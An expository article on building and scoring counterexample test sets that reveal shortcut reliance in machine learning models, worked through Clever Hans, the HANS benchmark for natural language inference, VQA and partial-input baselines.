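# Counterexample Test Sets for Detecting Shortcut Reliance in AI Models: Construction, Scoring and Limits

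## What a shortcut is and how counterexamples reveal it

A counterexample test set consists of items on which a particular shortcut gives the wrong answer. Researchers build such sets because an AI model can score well on an ordinary test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, an image classifier meant to recognise cows may have learned to detect grass instead. Photographs of cows in fields won't reveal this, because they all contain both cows and grass, but a photograph of a cow on a beach will.

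The problem is older than computers, and the standard illustration is a horse.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that seemed able to count, add, read and keep track of the calendar, answering questions by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans* (1911), explained how the horse did it. He showed Hans cards with numerals on them, sometimes without letting anyone present see them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 trials when the questioner did not.

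Blinders had a similar effect. Hans got 2 of 35 answers right when they hid the questioner, but 89% right in the 56 trials where he wore them and could still see the questioner, so discomfort from the blinders did not cause his errors. He was relying on the questioner's unintentional movements. After setting a problem, questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began tapping. When the count reached the right number, they gave a tiny upward jerk of the head, and he stopped.

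In machine learning terms, the head movement was a *spurious cue*, a feature of the input that accompanies the right answer in some data but does not make it right. The *intended rule* is the way of reaching the answer that the task's designers want, which here meant working out the sum and tapping the total. Stopping when the head went up was a *shortcut*, a decision rule that uses a spurious cue in place of the intended rule. No number of normal performances could have shown which rule was in use, because every questioner who knew the answer also supplied the cue.

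Hans failed when the cue was taken away, but an animal can fail for many reasons. In Pfungst's most telling trials, the cue signalled a wrong answer. When he asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent over until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Another 26 trials of this sort gave similar results. A horse that was bad at sums might have tapped any number, but Pfungst could predict that a horse following the questioner's posture would tap 14. Researchers use a counterexample set to test a model in the same way. They identify the cue, work out which wrong answer it leads to, and check whether the model gives that answer.

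### Shortcuts in trained models

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gathered failures from image recognition, language processing and other areas and argued that shortcut learning causes many of them. As a simple demonstration, they trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A model could solve this task in at least three ways, by using shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the researchers put the shapes in other places, which showed that it had learned location.

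Nothing in the training data marked shape as the better rule. People would go by shape, but that preference comes from outside the data, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". Anyone who builds a counterexample set therefore has to state the intended rule first, and a critic who rejects that rule can dispute the result.

The example of the cow on the beach comes from Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018). *Recognition in Terra Incognita* shows how a commercial image-tagging service labelled three photographs. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For a third picture, it returned "mammal" but not "cow". These photographs are only an illustration, but the paper also reports error rates on images from 20 automatic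 wildlife cameras. A classifier trained on images from some of the camera locations misidentified 19% of the animals in new images from those locations and 41% in images from locations not used in training.

So something about the familiar places had been helping, though the experiment does not show what. When the researchers trained and tested on images cropped to the animal, which removes most of the background, the error rate fell to 8% at familiar locations and 20% at new ones, so it was still more than twice as high at the new locations. Testing a model in unfamiliar places can reveal that it depends on the surroundings. A counterexample set is a narrower test, because its builder chooses one cue and makes it point to a wrong answer.

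### Why an ordinary test set cannot separate the two rules

An *ordinary test set* comes from the same source as the training data. Developers usually collect one large dataset, set aside a random part for testing and train on the rest. Such a test can detect a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on spurious cues, because the random split puts the same cues in both parts.

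Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, describe an example from medical speech recordings. Researchers often record patients in one room and healthy volunteers in another. A model can then predict the diagnosis from the room's acoustics, scoring well on test recordings from the same rooms but poorly on recordings made elsewhere. To check for this, they suggest training a classifier on only the silent stretches of the recordings. If it beats chance, the recording conditions are correlated with the diagnosis. This classifier is a *partial-input baseline*, a model given too little of the input to do the task properly, so any success must come from cues in what remains.

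A model that relies on a shortcut can get the same score on an ordinary test as one that follows the intended rule. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, each with two possible answers, and a cue matches the correct answer on 950 of them. Those 950 are *cue-aligned items*, on which the shortcut and the intended rule give the same answer. The other 50 are *cue-conflicting items*, on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A model that uses only the cue scores 95%, and so does a model that follows the intended rule but errs on 5% of items of each kind. If both models are then tested on 200 more cue-conflicting items that are otherwise no harder than the original 1,000, the first gets all of them wrong and the second should get about 190 right.

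| Model | 950 cue-aligned items | 50 cue-conflicting items | Ordinary score | 200 new cue-conflicting items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the cue | 950 right | 0 right | 95% | 0% |
| Follows the intended rule, 5% error | about 902 right | about 48 right | 95% | about 95% |

The models have identical ordinary scores but almost nothing else in common. Ordinary scores are just as unhelpful for spotting models that rely on the cue only some of the time. If a model follows the cue on a share *s* of the items, regardless of their kind, and the intended rule on the rest, its ordinary score is 0.95*s* + 0.95(1 − *s*), which equals 0.95 for any *s*. On the new items its score is 0.95(1 − *s*), which falls steadily as reliance on the cue grows. At *s* = 0.5 it is 47.5%, though on a two-answer task random guessing would score about the same. A score near zero is easier to interpret because it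 requires systematic errors, which guessing does not produce.

The 50 conflicting items were already in the ordinary test, and anyone who knew of the cue could have scored them separately. Researchers who do this often report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue on which the model does worst. For pictures with and without cows, on and off grass, there are four such combinations. In the example above, the cue-only model has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and the other model about 95%. This method requires knowing which cue to sort by. If the cue matches the label every time, as with the stars and moons, the test contains no conflicting items and someone has to make them.

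The sum also depends on the new items being otherwise no harder. If the beach cows are smaller or blurrier than the field cows, a model that follows the intended rule will lose points on them too, so the gap between the two scores will no longer measure use of the cue alone.

### Two tasks: language inference and questions about images

Much of the research on counterexample sets concerns two tasks. One is *natural language inference* (NLI), which means judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues published 570,152 such pairs in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). One has the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport". The right label is entailment, because the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. The other labels are contradiction,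 for a hypothesis that the premise rules out, and neutral, for one that may or may not be true.

The word "not" is a spurious cue in this task. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) point out in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that it appears often in the contradiction examples of standard training sets, so a model might answer "contradiction" whenever it sees the word. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and the hypothesis "The animals are not sitting on a couch" form a cue-conflicting item, because the hypothesis contains "not" but the premise entails it.

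NLI also provides a real example of this arithmetic. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, on the same NLI data. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. The researchers then tested them on HANS, a counterexample set for shortcuts based on shared words. Some HANS items swap the subject and object in the hypothesis. For instance, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these items ranged from 0% to 66.2%, so even the best copy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The ordinary test, where scores differed by only about one point, did not reveal this 66-point spread.

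*Visual question answering* (VQA) is the task of answering a written question about an image. Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *VQA*, proposed the task and released about 760,000 questions on a quarter of a million images. An item might be a photograph of a town square with the question "Is there a clock tower in the picture?" and the answer "yes". The wording of the question is the cue, because people wrote the questions while looking at the pictures and seldom asked about clock towers that were not there. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, found that answering "yes" to every question that begins "Do you see a" is correct 87% of the time, without reading the rest of the question or looking at the image. They also trained a partial-input baseline on the questions alone. It scored 48% on the whole test, compared with 60% for the strongest model they tried,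 which also used the images.

Here, a cue-conflicting item pairs the same question with an image of a town square that has no clock tower. For most of the questions, Goyal and colleagues collected a second, similar image with a different answer. A model that ignores images gives the same answer both times, so it must get at least one wrong. They used the new pairs for training as well as testing. Training on them was an early *debiasing method*, a change to training data or procedure meant to reduce reliance on a spurious cue.

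### What "adversarial" means

Many papers call counterexample sets "adversarial", which can confuse readers because the term has another meaning in image recognition. There, an "adversarial example" is usually an image changed in a way that people can hardly see but that makes a network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found such images by searching for the change that most increased the network's error. In the notation of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), the altered input x̃ lies at a very small distance ‖x − x̃‖ from the natural input x, and the two can look identical to people.

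The builder of a counterexample set makes a change that people can see, such as moving a cow from a field to a beach. The builder starts from a cue that people can name and needs no access to the model. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, describe the weakness they found as the opposite of the one that invisible changes exploit. A network fooled by an invisible change is too sensitive, since it treats two versions of the same thing as different. The reading systems they tested were too stable. When a passage included an added sentence that shared many words with the question but did not answer it, the systems took their answer from that sentence. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, though. Geirhos and colleagues think that invisible adversarial examples arise at least partly from shortcuts, because networks can use patterns in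 images that people cannot see.

"Adversarial" can also describe a test aimed at a particular model rather than at a cue. Jia and Liang built both kinds. In one test they added a suitable sentence chosen at random, and in another they tried several and kept the one that lowered the model's score most. Phang, Chen and colleagues warn in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) that tests of the second kind may be unfair to the model they target. In The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (2019), Benjamin Heinzerling objects to also using the term for tests whose builders have only made the cues uninformative. A model that follows a shortcut has to guess on such a test, but the test does not mislead it. Pfungst's trials differed in the same way. Hans had no usable signal when the questioner did not know the number, but he got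 a false one when the questioner stayed bent over until the count reached 14.

### Three claims to keep apart

People use results from counterexample sets to support three claims: that a model relies on a given cue, that it does not rely on that cue, and that it generalises, meaning it answers correctly on inputs unlike those it trained on. Each claim needs its own evidence. To show reliance, a tester needs errors that match the answer the cue suggests, on items the model could otherwise have answered correctly. To show that a model does not rely on a cue, a tester needs good performance on items where reliance would have noticeably lowered it, and even then the finding covers only that cue in the forms tested.

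A claim of generalisation goes much further, covering inputs that no one has listed. The stars and moons show the difference between the last two claims. A network that still names the shapes correctly after they have moved around the picture does not depend on location, but it may be counting white pixels, in which case it will fail on a large moon. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) describes a way of training several models that score alike on ordinary data but behave differently elsewhere. It extends the warning to any test on data unlike the training data, cautioning that a model may do well on such data by accident and still fail unexpectedly.

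## A complete example: testing for word-overlap shortcuts with HANS

HANS, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, grew out of a suspicion that models might judge entailment by shared words. In an example from McCoy and colleagues, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" implies the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A model might correctly answer "entailment" because it worked out who paid whom, or only because every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. If the premise is changed to "The actor was paid by the judge", a model that relies on matching words will still answer "entailment", which is now wrong.

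### Three shortcuts and why a model might learn them

The paper defines three shortcuts, or heuristics, that a model might use. A model using the *lexical overlap* shortcut predicts that a premise implies any hypothesis made only from the premise's words, in any order. The *subsequence* shortcut covers only hypotheses that are an unbroken run of words from the premise. For the *constituent* shortcut, that run must also be a complete grammatical unit, such as a clause.

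| Shortcut | Pair it gets right | Pair it gets wrong | Supporting pairs in MNLI | Contradicting pairs in MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | "The lawyer was advised by the actor" → "The actor advised the lawyer" | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" → "Tourists helped the lawyer" | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
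| Constituent | "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" → "The actor slept" | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

The counts come from MNLI, a widely used training set of 392,702 sentence pairs from several genres. The lexical overlap counts include the subsequence counts, which include the constituent counts. The lexical overlap shortcut applies to 2,419 training pairs and gives the correct label for 89% of them. The 261 pairs it gets wrong are less than 0.1% of MNLI, so training does little to discourage the shortcut.

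Even those 261 pairs may do little to discourage a model from relying on word overlap. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as with "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever a negation disappears and still rely on matching words everywhere else. A few pairs are harder to explain with another shortcut. For example, one premise is that a subcategory of accuracy is consistency, which does not entail that accuracy is a subcategory of consistency. McCoy and colleagues thought such pairs were too rare to stop a model from learning the word-overlap shortcut, and conjectured that any NLI dataset written by crowd workers would have the same shortage.

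### Building the items

Because MNLI has so few contradicting pairs, the researchers generated their own from templates. A template is a pair of sentence frames with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. One has the premise "The [noun 1] [preposition] the [noun 2] [verb]" and the hypothesis "The [noun 2] [verb]". Filling the slots can give the premise "The lawyer near the actor ran" and the hypothesis "The actor ran", which does not follow from it.

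For each of three shortcuts, HANS has five templates on which the shortcut gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each of the 30 templates has 1,000 items, for a total of 30,000, half of them cue-aligned and half cue-conflicting. The aligned half is needed because a model that answered "non-entailment" to everything would get a perfect score on the conflicting half.

The items for a broad shortcut never also fit a narrower one. For example, the hypothesis in a lexical overlap item is never an unbroken run of words from the premise. This lets the researchers score the three shortcuts separately.

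They also guarded against two other explanations for the results. The first was plausibility. If they had reversed "The student read the book", a model could have rejected the new sentence just because books do not read. They therefore chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so many HANS sentences describe people such as doctors, judges and senators advising or thanking one another.

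The other was unfamiliar grammar. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not imply that the doctor believed the lawyer, but a model can only know this if it has learned that a clause can follow "believed". It would be unfair to fail a model that had only seen the verb followed by a noun, so the researchers used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction the item requires.

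MNLI has three labels, but on many HANS items it is unclear whether "neutral" or "contradiction" is right. For example, "The judge helped the actor" leaves open whether the actor also helped the judge, which points to "neutral", but many readers would take it to suggest that the actor did not, which points to "contradiction". McCoy and colleagues therefore merged the two labels into "non-entailment". They took each model's highest-scoring label and converted it afterwards. Adding the "neutral" and "contradiction" scores together instead, or merging the labels before training, made little difference.

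### What the models did

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI, three of which seemed likely to use particular shortcuts. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words between the two sentences without regard to their order, so it might rely on lexical overlap. ESIM processes words in sequence, so it might rely on subsequences. SPINN builds a sentence from its grammatical parts, so it might rely on constituents. The fourth model, BERT, was pretrained on a large amount of general text and was among the best NLI models of the time.

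The table gives each model's accuracy in percent.

| Model | MNLI test | Aligned: lexical overlap | Aligned: subsequence | Aligned: constituent | Conflicting: lexical overlap | Conflicting: subsequence | Conflicting: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

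Every model was nearly perfect when the cue pointed to the right answer, but when it pointed to the wrong one, most scores were below 10% and none exceeded 16%. BERT's average over all of HANS is about 55%, which looks like guessing, but a model that guessed would have scored about 50% on both halves instead of making errors mainly where the cue was misleading.

The results mostly did not show the expected match between models and shortcuts. All four models did badly on all three kinds of item. DA has no information about word order, so it can only be using overlap in general. ESIM has that information but behaved the same way. SPINN did somewhat better than DA and ESIM on the subsequence and constituent items where the cue misled. It also did slightly worse on constituent items where the cue was right, as one would expect of a model less likely to treat every clause in the premise as true.

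Results for single templates show where BERT had learned more than word overlap. It scored 39% on conjunctions, where the correct answer is that "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not mean that the actor saw the doctor. It scored 0% on subject-object swaps. It correctly labelled a clause introduced by "if" or a similar word as not entailed about half the time, but it never did so for the main clause of such a sentence.

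Some of BERT's 39% accuracy probably comes from a general tendency to answer "non-entailment" when the premise contains "and". On the conjunction items where the cue was right, BERT scored 77%, compared with at least 98% on the other aligned lexical overlap templates. It therefore answered "non-entailment" to 23% of the conjunction items that were entailed and 39% of those that were not.

### Were the items simply too hard?

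A model could fail HANS because the sentences are difficult, so the researchers also tested people on part of it. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk averaged 76%, and three linguists who had not heard of the project averaged 97%. The crowd average covers the 95 workers who got all ten simple control questions right and excludes the 105 who did not. Workers from the same platform had scored 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, so HANS is harder for people as well.

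Psychologists are familiar with some of this difficulty. In one experiment, some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. The subsequence items in HANS include sentences of this type, so people may sometimes make the same mistake as a model that relies on the shortcut.

Overall, though, the crowd workers' errors did not follow the word-overlap cue. They scored 75% when the right answer was "entailment" and 77% when it was "non-entailment". Difficulty can explain lower accuracy on both halves of the test, but it can't easily explain why BERT scored more than 95% on one half and less than 15% on the other.

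### Retraining the models on similar items

The scores show that the models behaved as if they used the shortcuts, but not why. The models may have been incapable of anything better, or training on MNLI may not have required them to learn it. McCoy and colleagues tested these explanations by adding 30,000 new items to the training data, about 8% of the size of MNLI. The new items used the same 30 templates as HANS, but none of the items appeared in HANS.

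After retraining, BERT scored 100% in all six categories, ESIM at least 99%, and SPINN at least 90%. These models could evidently learn to separate the two kinds of item, so the lack of contradicting examples in MNLI was a large part of the problem. DA still scored only 26% on the cue-conflicting lexical overlap items because it has no access to word order, and more data cannot change that. The extra items slightly improved BERT's and ESIM's scores on the MNLI test but lowered DA's from 72.4% to 66.0% and SPINN's from 67.0% to 63.9%.

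A perfect score after this kind of training could mean only that the model has memorised the templates. To check, the researchers retrained the models five more times, each time leaving out six of the 30 templates and testing on those six. BERT scored above 90% on 15 of the withheld templates and below 50% on 12.

Some of what BERT learned did transfer. Its accuracy on subject-object swaps rose from 0% to 100%, although the new training items contained none. On sentences beginning with words like "probably", which do not imply that the event happened, its accuracy rose from 8% to 84%. It was still 96% on sentences beginning with words like "certainly", which do imply that the event happened, so BERT had not merely started rejecting every sentence that opens with an adverb.

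The results for passive sentences were very different. Before the extra training, BERT correctly accepted every entailed passive, such as the inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors." When the researchers left these items out of the extra training data but kept the non-entailed passives, BERT's accuracy on the entailed passives fell to 0%. When they did the reverse, it scored 0% on the non-entailed passives. Both times, BERT gave passives the only label they had in the extra training data. McCoy and colleagues suggest that in the first case BERT had learned to treat every passive premise as a case of non-entailment, which would be a new shortcut replacing the old one.

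Another pair of withheld templates shows that a single high score can be misleading. BERT scored 100% on sentences such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which do not imply that the senators ran. But it now also answered "non-entailment" to nearly all sentences with "because", where the clause is implied, so its score on those fell from 100% to 3%.

Finally, the researchers tried another team's dataset, built from comparisons such as whether one animal is nastier than another. It has different vocabulary from HANS, a type of sentence that HANS does not contain, and many implausible statements, but the premise and hypothesis still share all their words. Training with HANS-like items raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 100%. The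 benefit therefore extended beyond HANS's templates but depended heavily on sentence length. The researchers guess that length mattered because most HANS sentences are short.

### HANS scores since 2019

The original results come from older models, but the pattern is easy to reproduce. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT with standard training scores 84.6% on MNLI but averages 9.5% on the cue-conflicting lexical overlap items, with wide variation between training runs.

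Larger language models do better but can show the same imbalance when they train on MNLI. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two such models further on a small part of MNLI and tested them on HANS with no advice about shortcuts in the prompt. Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.9% on entailed items and 39.2% on non-entailed items, while Qwen 2.5 7B scored 99.2% and 45.1%. Both scored at least 92% on MNLI. Training with written descriptions of the right principle and the misleading one raised the scores on non-entailed items to 47.5% and 50.3%, still no better than guessing.

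Most people now use language models by prompting them, without task-specific training. Honda and Oka (2025), in *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, put eight solved NLI examples from the corpus of Bowman and colleagues into each prompt. They tested on samples of up to 500 HANS items and averaged four such runs. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, asked GPT-4o to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the hypothesis logically follows from the premise. Feng, An and colleagues (2025), in *C2PO*, asked for one of the three usual NLI labels and focused on the lexical overlap items.

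| Model | Prompt | HANS accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Eight solved examples | 88% | Honda and Oka |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Eight solved examples | 87% | Honda and Oka |
| GPT-4o | Yes-or-no question, no examples | 82% | Min and colleagues |
| Phi-4 14B | Eight solved examples | 81% | Honda and Oka |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | Eight solved examples | 75% | Honda and Oka |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Eight solved examples | 73% | Honda and Oka |
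| GPT-4 | Choice of three labels | 65% | Feng and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Choice of three labels, no examples | 57% | Feng and colleagues |

GPT-4o's scores fall between the crowd workers' 76% and the linguists' 97%, though both groups judged only a small selection of items. The prompt can also affect scores considerably. When Honda and Oka had Gemini 2.0 Flash write an argument for each possible label before choosing one, its score rose from 73% to 85%. The prompts and items differed between the GPT-4 and GPT-4o tests, so it is unclear how much of the gap in their scores comes from the models. All of these models are much weaker than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

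These overall scores also omit the most informative part of the original experiment, the comparison between the two halves. GPT-4o's 82% could mean 82% on both halves, which would show no particular weakness for shared words, or 100% on the cue-aligned items and 64% on the others, which would be a milder version of BERT's problem. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) tests the same three shortcuts and shows how large a gap an average can hide. It gives two scores per shortcut for Gemini-Pro, an earlier Google model, with three solved examples in the prompt. They were 95% and 93% for lexical overlap, but 94% and 37% for subsequences and 96% and 30% for constituents.

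A higher HANS score may not mean a better model. Min and colleagues also tried adding a graph of each sentence's meaning to the prompt. GPT-4o then answered "no" to 1,759 more of the 30,000 HANS items, and its score rose from 82% to 87%. With the same addition on MNLI, it answered "no" to 2,274 more of about 10,000 items, and its accuracy fell from 91% to 75%. The researchers concluded that the graphs had exaggerated superficial differences between sentences.

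Direct training can also still raise the score close to its maximum, as it did in 2019. Feng and colleagues reached 99.6% with a 14-billion-parameter model after training it on data derived partly from HANS. Because HANS has been public since 2019, newer models' training data may accidentally include its items or templates.

*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) avoids that problem with 368 new NLI items that none of the tested models could have seen. The researchers deleted words from the items and measured how much accuracy each model kept. All eight language models kept more of their accuracy on items in the style of MNLI than on items without MNLI's cues, so cues of some kind were still helping them. The experiment did not isolate word overlap, which the paper lists among the cues still to be examined.

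## Finding a shortcut worth testing

HANS began with a specific suspicion about shared words, and counts from the training data showed that a shortcut based on them would usually give the right answer there. Most evaluators start with less, perhaps only a score that looks too good. They can find a shortcut to test by hiding part of the input, counting possible cues, reading the model's errors or having a program search for patterns.

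### Partial-input baselines

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to build a partial-input baseline. The evaluator chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test item down to that part, trains a new model on the shortened training items and tests it on the shortened test items. In NLI, the usual choice is to keep only the hypothesis. A model that never sees the premise should do little better than always guessing the most common label.

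In 2018 two teams found that a model given only the hypothesis can do far better than always guessing the most common label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on hypotheses from SNLI, the corpus of Bowman and colleagues. It scored 67.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common label. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tried a neural version on ten datasets and beat the most common label on six, with 69.0% on SNLI. A high score alone doesn't show that the hypotheses reveal the labels. On one of the other four datasets their baseline scored 85%, the same as a model that gave one answer every time.

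The cues came from the way people wrote the items. SNLI's crowd workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, and they fell into habits. To contradict a caption about some activity, they often wrote that the person was asleep. For a neutral hypothesis, they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues note that this phrase appeared in the example in the workers' instructions. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on NLI data written by language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's items did much better on other language models' items than on SNLI, so the models' items may share patterns that differ from those in the crowd workers' items.

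A baseline can succeed without relying on a spurious cue. One of Poliak and colleagues' datasets has hypotheses about whether something mentioned in a sentence was sentient. Their baseline correctly classified experts as sentient and a campaign as not sentient, which takes only ordinary knowledge of what the words mean.

For questions about images and video, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to separate the two explanations in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*. They give a language model the questions and answer options without the images or video, and score it before and after training on part of the test set. They score each question with a model that did not train on it. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding from video, the score rose from 24.7 to 42.7, so the questions contain patterns that a model can learn. For instance, more than half of the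 counting questions have the answer "2". On MMMU, a test that draws on specialist knowledge, the same training did not raise the score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images. Brown and colleagues attribute most of that success to what models already know.

A dataset may still contain cues when a partial-input baseline fails. Feng and colleagues show this with an artificial dataset that has one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words together reveal the label, but neither does so alone, so every partial-input baseline performs no better than chance. Real data have milder versions of this problem. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI, and adding just the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, solving about 15% of the items that had seemed to contain no shortcut. The word-overlap cue behind HANS is also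 of this kind, because measuring overlap requires both sentences.

### Counting cues against labels

A baseline's score shows that the data contain some cue but not which one. To identify it, an evaluator can count how often each label appears among the items containing a given word, and repeat this for every word. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI were in items labelled as contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". The same method works for cues that are not words. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

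Ranking words by these shares alone puts words that occur once at the top, because a single item always has 100% of its labels in one place. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard test that takes frequency into account:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of items that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those items with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were unrelated to the label. With three balanced labels, as in SNLI, p₀ is one third.

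Suppose a dataset has two balanced labels and a word appears in 400 items, 240 of them with the same label. Then p̂ is 0.6, p₀ is 0.5, and the denominator is √(0.25/400) = 0.025, so z = 0.1/0.025 = 4. An excess this large would occur by chance about three times in 100,000.

That result would be convincing for a word chosen in advance, but not for one found by checking a whole vocabulary. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, and about one of them would reach z = 4 by chance. They therefore divided their significance level of 0.01 by the number of words, which raises the required z to roughly 5. The word in the example would miss this threshold with 240 items out of 400 but pass with 250.

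A high z also does not mean that a cue is worth using. A word that appears in 40,000 items, 51% of which have the same label, has a z of 4 as well, but a model that relied on it would be wrong almost half the time. Once z has ruled out luck, p̂ and n are more informative for choosing a shortcut to test, because they show how often the shortcut would be right and how many items it could affect.

Gardner and colleagues also model how such an excess arises. In their model, writers draft balanced items but discard a share r of those that pair the word with one of the labels. Among the kept items that contain the word, the other label's share is then 1/(2 − r). Discarding a third gives 0.6, as in the example. Collecting more items from the same writers doesn't remove the cue, because the share would stay at 0.6 and z would rise.

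### Is every informative word a spurious cue?

The test treats any departure from p₀ as suspect, which is a strong assumption. Gardner and colleagues defend it by arguing that language understanding should be treated as a *competency problem*, which they define as a task in which no single feature carries any information about the label. On this view, every correlation between one word and a label is spurious. A film review with the word "amazing" is probably positive, but the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader would not judge by it alone.

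Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that this groups together very different cases. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so that in "the pizza was amazing" both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, while changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is likely to break in new data, because it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

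Eisenstein adds that the balance Gardner and colleagues ask for hardly ever occurs. "Delicious" would carry no information about a review's sentiment only if negative reviews called food "not delicious" as often as positive ones called it "delicious", and nobody would call a set of restaurant reviews biased for failing to meet that condition. In his view, a cue must correlate with the label to be spurious, but correlation alone is not enough, and judging whether the cue is spurious also requires knowledge of the task.

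The disagreement is partly about the intended rule. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful for someone who only wants to sort reviews, but object to its use in a test of whether a machine understands language. Eisenstein's substitution check is more useful for building counterexamples. A feature is a good candidate for testing if an evaluator can change it without changing the right answer.

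Some cues fail that check and are still worth testing. One is the word "not" in NLI, because adding it to a hypothesis often changes the right label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that such features are the more common kind in language tasks. A model that ignored "not" would perform worse, so a counterexample set has to test whether the model uses the word together with the premise.

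### Reading errors and searching automatically

Counting can only find features that someone thought to count. On a dataset called FN+, Poliak and colleagues' baseline did better than always guessing the most common label, even though few frequent words were strongly associated with either label. They split the score by label and found that nearly all the gain came from non-entailed items. They then read 200 hypotheses, sorted by the correct label and the baseline's answer. Among those the baseline labelled correctly, 88% of the 50 entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of the 50 non-entailed ones.

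The dataset's construction explains the difference. Its builders made non-entailed hypotheses by swapping in a word that did not fit, which produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". A model might therefore learn to reject anything ungrammatical, a shortcut that no list of words would have revealed. Correct answers on these data can't show that the model uses this shortcut, because bad grammar and non-entailment usually occur together. Ungrammatical hypotheses that are entailed would be a better test.

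Software can do some of this sorting. Li, Hoogs and Xu (2022), in *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, train a second network to divide images with the same correct label into two groups, so that the classifier's average confidence in that label differs as much as possible between them. A person can then look for what the images in each group have in common. For a classifier of perceived gender, the method pointed to the amount of visible hair. The training also penalises uneven splits, because without this penalty the second network could put every image in one group. The penalty has a drawback, because real cues are often unevenly distributed. For example, a dataset may have many more long-haired women than short-haired ones.

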